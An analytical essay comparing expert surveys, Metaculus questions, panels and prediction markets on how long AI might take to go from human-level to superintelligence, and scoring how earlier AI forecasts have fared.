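Between March and July 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI from August 2032 to November 2030. They also raised their estimate of the best score any AI would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, from 91.4 to 96.5 percent. They were evidently responding to better models. It is unclear whether their estimate of the gap between general AI and superintelligence also changed in those months, because the previous dated median for that gap is from October 2025.

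No single model release can be linked to the changes in the forecast gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. The dated medians were recorded between three months and more than two years apart, and AI companies released many models in each interval. A daily record would help, but even if the median fell in the week of a major release, the cause might be new forecasters drawn to the site by the news.

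Metaculus could settle much of this from its own records, because it has to track the order of forecasts to weight them. It could check whether the median still falls when it counts only the 283 people who had answered by November 2024. It could also take only the people who answered all three questions and compare their answers on the gap, weak AGI and general AI.

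## 2025 and 2026: panels and markets that ask how much AI will speed up progress

The AI Impacts surveys and the Metaculus questions define two milestones and ask how far apart they will be. The AI Impacts surveys also asked whether a feedback loop in AI research could greatly speed up technological progress. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 focused on that loop, asking how much faster AI will improve once it can do AI research.

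One reason for the new emphasis is that AI companies are now starting to pursue AI systems that design ever better successors, an idea that was abstract and futuristic until recently, as Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said it was hard to predict exactly how much automated research would accelerate progress.

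Questions about acceleration also have practical advantages. Their authors don't have to define superintelligence, and forecasters can learn within a few years whether they were right. But acceleration alone doesn't determine the gap. Suppose superintelligence is *D* years of progress beyond human-level AI at today's pace, and research then runs *s* times as fast. The gap is

*D* / *s*

With a threefold speedup, three years of progress take one year and thirty years of progress take ten. So two people who agree about the speedup *s* can still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast, if they disagree about how much progress it requires.

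### Six years of progress in two

In 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, tried out a question about acceleration on eight AI experts and ten superforecasters. The superforecasters had a top record in an earlier forecasting tournament or on the website Good Judgment Open. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

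The forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute is a single measure that combines gains from larger computers and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. To compare models of very different ability, forecasters were to imagine a panel of experts judging how much economic value each model could produce.

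This test is demanding because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold every year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups considered a large acceleration in physical computing power unlikely. They thought rapid gains would most likely come from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run.

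These numbers are low because forecasters may doubt that AI will automate research in time, or that automating it would speed progress up that much. The deadline matters a great deal, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If progress in 2027 were normal, progress in 2028 would have to be five times as fast as normal for the two years to total six years' worth.

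METR and the institute asked for the same forecast on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, which partly separated the two doubts. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only from 20 to 20.5 percent. METR concluded that seeing how AI does on such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups.

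Even assuming AI that beats researchers at a month of their own work, the typical forecaster in each group put the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 at only about one in five. Some may have expected other obstacles, such as the supply of chips, and some may have thought that too little time would remain before 2029.

The superforecasters' answers also show that they doubted AI would beat the researchers. Someone who gives 8 percent overall and 18 percent if AI beats the researchers can think AI has at most a 44 percent chance of doing so, because 0.44 × 0.18 is about 0.08. The same calculation for the experts gives a limit of 98 percent, so their forecast may have hardly changed because they already expected AI to beat the researchers. They may also have thought that month-long projects were a poor guide to acceleration.

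Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take people about a day, changed few forecasters' minds, since many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

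The two groups differed most about what would follow. Both estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a COVID-level disaster and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. So people who gave the same probability of acceleration may have been imagining AI systems with very different abilities.

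With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, and one expert changing their answer could move it by several points. METR calls the results only suggestive, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. The pilot is more useful for showing which evidence would persuade people than for its percentages. It also can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts question about a tenfold speedup, which, as Grace reported, covered all technology and counted from the arrival of HLMI.

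### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute introduced a much larger project, LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month, LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public.

Its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about the feedback loop. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* approach the subject indirectly, through things that an intelligence explosion ought to affect:

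| Median expert forecast | Recent level | End of 2030 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems | | 33% | |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Capacity of very large data centers | 36 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts | |
| Share of new hires at top technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | about 7% | about 7.8% |

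None of these forecasts looks like an explosion. The value per employee would rise by about 7 percent a year until 2030 and by about 5 percent a year in the 2030s, so growth would slow in the decade when a feedback loop should be speeding it up. Forecasters expected data centers to grow by about 17 percent a year, in line with the International Energy Agency's projections.

But these measures are poor substitutes for a question about the loop. Share prices can rise in a bubble or fall despite real technical progress, and some panelists did attribute high valuations to a bubble. A company whose AI did all its research might still keep its staff for other work. The programming score is the most direct measure, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed.

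#### AGI by 2050, if it comes

In the eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

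In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, and their median year was 2047.

The year 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI won't come this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057. The page also gives two definitions. In the main text, the AI must outperform the 90th percentile, but in a footnote it must outperform "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

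Either way, this AGI is an easier target than HLMI, which must also do physical work and be cheaper than people. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI by 2047, yet LEAP's experts gave a later date for AGI, even though they answered after much more progress. This is probably partly because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers.

The institute reported no forecast of how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. Its closest question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10.

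Experts had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among participants who answered both times, the average expected level rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Three quarters of them stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The scale measures what a technology does to society, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2039 could reasonably doubt that its effect would match that of the rise of humans within a year. The institute's next wave, described in its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophic risk, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI.

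### What share of the panel will say "rapid"?

LEAP's first wave included a question about something close to an intelligence explosion. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into days and weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute misdescribed the answers in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, writing that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress.

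LEAP asked its panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. It did not ask them for the chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

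Two panelists can both answer 23 percent and still disagree about how likely "rapid" is to win the vote. One is certain that 23 percent of the panel will vote for "rapid" in 2030, because a minority always sees AI that way, and so gives it no chance of winning. The other thinks there is a 23 percent chance of an explosion so obvious that everybody votes for "rapid", and otherwise expects no such votes. This panelist's answer is the average of the possible results, and also the chance that "rapid" wins. The average share equals the probability of winning only if the panel is always unanimous.

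A co-author of the report defended the question in the comments, arguing that asking people to predict their colleagues' later judgments gives the institute a result to score them against, which a vague scenario wouldn't provide. The co-author still thought the answers could be expressed as the probability that reality would best match each scenario, but agreed to explain this more clearly. By December 2, the institute had changed the report and the launch post to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". The forum post gives much of the credit to titotal, a blogger who persuaded the institute that it had made an error and later published a full explanation.

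The critics were right that the 23 percent is a forecast of opinion within the panel, not the chance that AI will compress years of research into days by 2030. The eighth wave's question about AGI avoids this problem because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree.

The forum post also argued that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It includes AI that can handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and household robots that can load a dishwasher, which Metaculus forecasters didn't expect until mid-2032. Someone who expected AI to stall would still have to choose it, and reading it first might make faster progress seem normal. The report's author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

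Nobody has tested whether the choice of scenarios changed the answers, but the large effect of wording in the AI Impacts surveys makes such an effect plausible. Another limitation is that "rapid", the top of the range, covers both a world with very good AI researchers and one with superintelligence. The author said the question was not designed to capture such extremes.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

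For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers to find out why people disagree about takeoff. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

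Most of the 25 researchers interviewed found it credible that AI could recursively improve itself, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubt about explosive growth because of technical limits, so at least eleven must have both named the risk and doubted an explosion. They could still worry because even a moderate acceleration could make AI advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it.

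The researchers mentioned computing power most often as a limit, in eleven interviews, followed by data, in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from running experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. A researcher at an AI company thought human time would stop holding research back once models became good enough at judging their own answers.

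Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher rejected the idea of a sudden change and expected something "much more gradual".

Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company staff said they had repeatedly seen skeptical predictions fail. They also said their leaders encourage discussion of self-improvement, while one PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics answered that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Company staff themselves mentioned that strong believers often leave universities to join the companies.

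Company researchers know more about unreleased models, so their opinion of the next year or two probably deserves more weight. They also have a stake in the answer. Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that improving AI at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority at these companies. Neither group has seen what happens after AI automates all of research, so company researchers have a much smaller advantage in predicting that period.

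The interviews can't show how large the division is among AI researchers generally. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional connections or recommendations from earlier participants. The lead author alone developed the categories for the transcripts, and the AI model Claude sorted people's positions for several of the comparisons. But the division suggests that a survey's results on takeoff could depend on how many company researchers it reaches.

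### Why markets price the gap badly

Prediction markets should have an advantage over interviews, because traders lose something when they are wrong. That advantage can be small, as in Manifold's market on whether the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence will last six months or less.

The price is weak evidence about takeoff, partly because Manifold's users decide by majority vote when the clock starts and stops, and they could start it with a system far below human level. Six months would then be a short time to reach superintelligence, even if the later stages went very quickly. The polls are also monthly, so they measure the gap crudely, and an exciting product launch could sway either vote.

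Distant payoffs are another problem, including on real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in ten years if the gap turns out to be short, and a trader thinks this has a 20 percent chance and can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere. For that trader, a "yes" share has an expected payout of 20 cents, which is worth about 12 cents today, and a "no" share is worth about 49 cents today. The trader will buy "yes" below 12 cents and "no" if "yes" costs more than 51 cents, but has no reason to trade at prices in between. If the contract paid after one year, that range would shrink to between 19 and 24 cents.

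Traders in a six-month contract would learn the result at most six months after human-level AI arrives, so their wait depends mainly on when that happens. A contract on whether the gap will exceed ten years can't pay out on "yes" for more than a decade. An exchange could partly offset the long wait by paying interest on traders' stakes.

When few people can profit by correcting a price, few people trade, and a single enthusiast can move it a long way. The price then reflects what a handful of people believed when they last looked at the market. Real money would attract more careful traders to a contract with a near date and a clear rule for settling it, but a contract on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence has neither.

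Money may also be worth less in exactly the outcome that traders are betting on. If a short gap leads to catastrophe, the winners may not be alive to collect. If it leads to enormous wealth for everyone, an extra dollar hardly matters. Let *p* be the trader's probability of a short gap and *w* the value of a dollar in that future compared with a dollar in the other. Leaving interest aside, the highest price at which "yes" is worth buying is

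*q* = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

If a dollar is worth a fifth as much after a fast takeoff, a trader who thinks the chance of one is 20 percent will pay only about 5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. Someone reading the price as a probability would conclude that the trader put the chance at about 5 percent. More trading wouldn't correct this error, because every trader who expects money to lose that much value has the same reason to pay too little.

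### Shorter forecasts in November 2026

In a survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026, more than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This can't be converted into an estimate of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A researcher might want a slowdown because superintelligence could follow human-level AI within months, or because today's systems are already causing harm.

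Two small forecasting groups gave dates that month that were much earlier than LEAP's. In the summer, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported only slightly shorter forecasts. By November 10, according to the project's next update, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, they will be at most a year apart. The group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Only six months earlier, LEAP's experts had given 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century. The small groups work on these forecasts continually and can revise them quickly,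 and the AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. But the groups consist of a few people who chose to study the subject because they take rapid progress seriously, so their revisions don't show that AI researchers in general now expect a short gap.

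## How the same groups' other forecasts have turned out

No one can check forecasts of the gap yet, but the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, the LEAP panelists and the Metaculus forecasters have also predicted many other things, some of which can already be checked.

### Ten tasks from the 2023 survey

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Grace and colleagues plotted most of the dates on a chart, but the two versions of their paper and a post by AI Impacts state a date in words for ten tasks. Scoring all ten avoids picking only the most striking ones.

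| Task | Even odds by | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch | 2028 | Done |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | 2028 | Done |
| Fake a new song by a particular artist well enough to fool experienced listeners | 2028 | Unclear |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | About 2030 | Unclear |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Unclear |
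| Explore a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it | 2035 | Unclear |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not done |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference | 2042 | Unclear |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Partly done |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done |

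AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the first two tasks are no longer in doubt. The forecast for the last task was far too late. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, 24 years earlier than the researchers had forecast. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

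The survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Whether AI has completed the task doesn't depend on who is right, because solving another long-standing problem would also count. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

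The theorem task is only partly done because the AI also has to come up with the theorems, but people posed both of these problems. Most of the five unclear tasks need a judge, such as a conference reviewer or an experienced listener. Some are probably feasible already, since a lab only has to be *able* to do them within a year.

As of 2026, AI has clearly done three of the ten tasks, all earlier than the researchers forecast. None of the ten forecast dates has arrived yet, so it is too early to tell whether any tasks will be late. The three early ones therefore don't prove that the researchers were too cautious.

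If the yearly chance is constant, even odds within 27 years imply about a 7 percent chance within the first three. Among 39 tasks, a few events that unlikely should happen even if the forecasts are good, so one task solved early doesn't discredit the other forecasts.

AI has now solved a long-unsolved math problem but still can't do everything people can, such as wire a house. Researchers had expected the opposite order. They forecast HLMI for 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve such a problem. That order was reasonable, because a machine could match people at everything and still fail at a problem that had defeated all mathematicians.

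### The panel's early misses

LEAP's experts also expected mathematics to take longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their median forecast as a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened within about a year of the forecast. The experts had considered it more likely than not by 2040, but assuming a constant yearly chance, their forecast implies only about a 6 percent chance in the first year.

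The panel did worse on programming. In its fourth wave, the median expert forecast a score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33 percent or higher even if later problem sets prove harder, so the forecast was less than half the true figure. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

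This miss is real but a little less dramatic than it looks. The test set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the previous leading models had solved just one each, but not all the same one, and together had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved. Some forecasters also anticipated it, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030.

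Like the ten tasks, these questions have distant deadlines. If the events happen early, that can show forecasters were too cautious, but no one can tell whether they were too bold until the deadlines pass. Forecasts whose dates have already passed are a fairer test.

### Forecasts that have come due

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked which of the 2016 survey's 32 tasks had been done by February 2023. Because the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a year, he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 tasks to be done by then, and judged that 10 were, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

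Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 if their forecast times had all been multiplied or divided by 1.5. Shuffling their dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

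This record is decent but not brilliant. A person who gave every task a 31 percent chance (ten of 32) would have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that percentage in 2016. Levermore scored only the answers of people asked for a number of years, and people asked for a probability were often more cautious. For a top-forty song, the first group gave a 50 percent chance within ten years, and the second gave 27.5 percent.

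Errors in both directions also partly cancel out in the average. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than expected at text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows the same pattern. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and a high-school history essay in 2023, the year forecast. The researchers had expected it to fold laundry as well as people by about mid-2021, but it had not done so when the magazine made its table.

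The researchers surveyed in 2016 had the overall pace of progress about right up to early 2023. When Grace and colleagues compared a later survey's forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results, they found that 15 had moved further into the future. Researchers made these more cautious forecasts shortly before a period of very fast progress.

#### A one-year test

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey whose forecasts could all be checked at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analyzed the answers of 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. This group expected HLMI far sooner than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed.

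| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
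| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Some had assumed that labs would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

Forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They predicted only half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Forecasters also expected far more Americans to be worried than actually were.

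Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians therefore have a Brier score of 0.26, close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent on each question would have received.

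In July 2023, Metaculus users expected weak AGI by January 2026, but that date passed without any system meeting the criteria. The criteria involving exam papers and an Atari game probably explain most of the delay, but forecasters could read those criteria when they made their predictions.

### Does the record say anything about the gap?

The argument for a shorter gap is that people who underestimate how fast AI takes over human tasks will probably also underestimate how fast it improves afterward. Whether that follows depends on why they were wrong.

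A researcher in 2023 might have expected HLMI in 24 years and superintelligence 19 years after that, roughly what the survey medians imply. If AI was ten years of progress closer to human level than the researcher thought, both dates move ten years closer and the gap stays at 19 years. If AI is instead improving twice as fast as the researcher thought, every waiting time halves and the gap shrinks to nine and a half years. An early solution to one famous problem is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show whether the gap should be shorter.

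Levermore's calculation is a rough test of the second story, because it stretches or shrinks all the waiting times by the same factor. Levermore found no sign that the researchers had misjudged the speed by as much as a factor of 1.5. But the calculation covers only the period up to February 2023, before GPT-4 was released.

Progress in mathematics since then is the best evidence for a short gap. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, within ten years. They expected it to take 27 years to solve a long-unsolved problem, at least 17 years longer. In July 2024, as Grace and colleagues mention, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In this one field, AI took 26 months to go from below the best school students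 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which no mathematician had managed.

That is a small takeoff, and it was much faster than the researchers expected. Other professions may not go the same way. An AI system can practice on millions of mathematical problems without waiting for anyone, because a computer can check the proofs, but it can't learn surgery or house wiring that way. AI Impacts' definition of superintelligence covers every profession, so the slowest one determines when it is reached.

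A forecast about songs or theorems also doesn't test anyone's understanding of what happens when AI takes over AI research, and the length of the gap depends heavily on that. AI may have managed some tasks earlier than forecast because companies spent more on chips than anyone expected. Spending can't grow that fast forever, and if it levels off around the time of HLMI, the same researchers could turn out to have predicted dates that were too late and still have underestimated the gap.

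Researchers' opinions about the causes of past progress lend this some support. The 2023 survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, a large number of automated researchers might soon run short of computers for their experiments. But suspiciously many respondents answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that they misunderstood the question. The effect of halving researchers' effort is also a poor guide to what would happen if a lab had a thousand times as many researchers.

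In the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much the scores mean. If a year of good benchmark forecasts can't separate people who expect human-level AI soon from those who don't, we can hardly use them to judge who is right about the years after human-level AI arrives.

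On balance, the record is a reason to think the researchers' estimated gap is too long for mental work whose results a computer can check, which may include much of AI research. It is a much weaker reason to shorten their estimate for every profession.

Anyone could test the connection better by using the anonymized answers from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to check whether the people who gave the most accurate dates for tasks also expected a shorter gap. About 250 people gave a date for each task, and only about a tenth of all respondents answered the question about the gap, so perhaps 25 people answered both that question and the one about a long-unsolved problem. An analysis would therefore have to pool many tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute plans something similar with LEAP, to find the most accurate panelists and see what else they believe.

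## What the answers say about expected takeoff speed

The AI researchers gave probabilities for a transition within two years and within thirty years, while Metaculus forecasters gave a full probability distribution over the number of months. Reading that distribution at 24 and 360 months makes the two groups' answers comparable.

In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance of a gap of 8.15 months or less, 50 percent for 29.9 months, 75 percent for 120 months and 87.9 percent for 600 months. Forecasters draw on a logarithmic axis, so it makes sense to interpolate in logarithms. For two years:

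25 + 25 × ln(24 / 8.15) / ln(29.87 / 8.15) ≈ 46 percent

For thirty years:

75 + 12.9 × ln(360 / 120) / ln(600 / 120) ≈ 84 percent

Interpolating on an ordinary axis would give 43 and 81 percent, so the method matters little.

| | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2025 | 46% | 84% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (medians) | 10% | 60% |

The groups disagree most about the first two years. The odds implied by the Metaculus figure are nearly eight times the researchers' odds for two years, and three and a half times for thirty.

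### Can the definitions explain it?

The Metaculus gap is far shorter than the gap from HLMI, although its lower starting point should, by itself, make it longer. It starts at weak AGI, a much lower bar than HLMI, which, as thezvi stresses, covers every task and not just the intellectual ones.

The end points have the opposite effect, because AI Impacts sets the higher one. The two gaps hardly overlap, so someone could give both answers without contradiction. But this would be an odd forecast, because AI would go from school mathematics to surgery in two and a half years and then slow down just when machines could do all the AI research.

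The researchers' other answers suggest that they didn't hold this view. They expected HLMI in 2047. The survey didn't ask about weak AGI, but Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Winning the Putnam mathematics competition and beating professional testers at every Atari game aren't on that list, so respondents expected both within ten years, and both are harder than the corresponding tasks on the weak AGI list. If the researchers would have put weak AGI at 2033, they expected about 14 years between it and HLMI. Metaculus users put that gap at 26 months around the same time. Even the respondents who gave the earlier HLMI dates, around 2040, would have expected a gap of about seven years.

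This estimate is unreliable because it subtracts one group forecast from another, and the researchers might also have expected the Turing test to delay weak AGI. But the difference would disappear only if they had expected weak AGI in about 2045. So the two groups probably disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and the definitions explain only part of the difference.

### Who answered, and how long they thought about it

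AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the question about the gap, whereas the 320 people who answered on Metaculus chose it themselves. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6 percent of the surveyed researchers said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Metaculus users who forecast the months between weak AGI and superintelligence are presumably more interested in the subject than those researchers, and people who find a fast takeoff plausible have more reason to be interested.

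The survey also underrepresented people in industry, who were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This may have lengthened the reported gap, because the academics Field and colleagues interviewed were more skeptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. However, the survey's "industry" category includes many firms that don't build leading models.

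Survey respondents and Metaculus users may also differ in how long they spend on the question. Grace and colleagues estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. Each person gave twelve numbers about four tasks, several more about human-level AI, and answers on the social effects of AI. They probably spent less than a minute on the two probabilities about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Metaculus users can take as long as they like, but nobody has measured how long they spend.

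Some of the shortest forecasts come from people who work on the question continually, such as Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Careful thought may have led them to expect a shorter gap, but they may also have chosen this work because they already expected one. Grace and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in answers about how good or bad HLMI would be. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71 percent gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. Those who had thought a lot may have done so because they were already worried. Full-time forecasters may also work in haste. Lifland and colleagues published their November 2026 update quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

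How the questions were asked probably widened the difference too. AI Impacts asked about fixed periods, a format that led researchers to give later dates in other forecasts, while the logarithmic axis on Metaculus may encourage shorter estimates. Asking both groups both questions would be a cheap way to find out how much of the disagreement is real.

### Fast, moderate or slow

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or more. These classes leave out a takeoff of three weeks or twelve years, so the table below counts takeoffs of up to one week as fast and those of ten years or more as slow.

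| | Fast: up to a week | Moderate: a week to ten years | Slow: over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2025 | 4–10% | 65–71% | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 0–10% | 19–37% | 63–71% |

The 25 percent for a slow takeoff on Metaculus needs no interpolation, because the upper quartile was exactly ten years. The figure for a fast takeoff is less certain, because Metaculus showed 1.2 percent for less than a day and the next published point is 25 percent at eight months. Interpolating with a straight line on the logarithmic axis puts about 10 percent below one week, while a bell-shaped curve puts about 4 percent there. Some of this probability may also come from forecasters who expect superintelligence before any system officially passes the weak AGI tests.

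The survey gives the researchers' estimates only for two and thirty years. Curves fitted to their medians put the probability within ten years at 29 to 37 percent, but the answers themselves show only that it lies between 10 and 60 percent. An intelligence explosion lasting a few days would be included in their 10 percent for two years, but the survey doesn't show whether a respondent expects that or a transition lasting 23 months.

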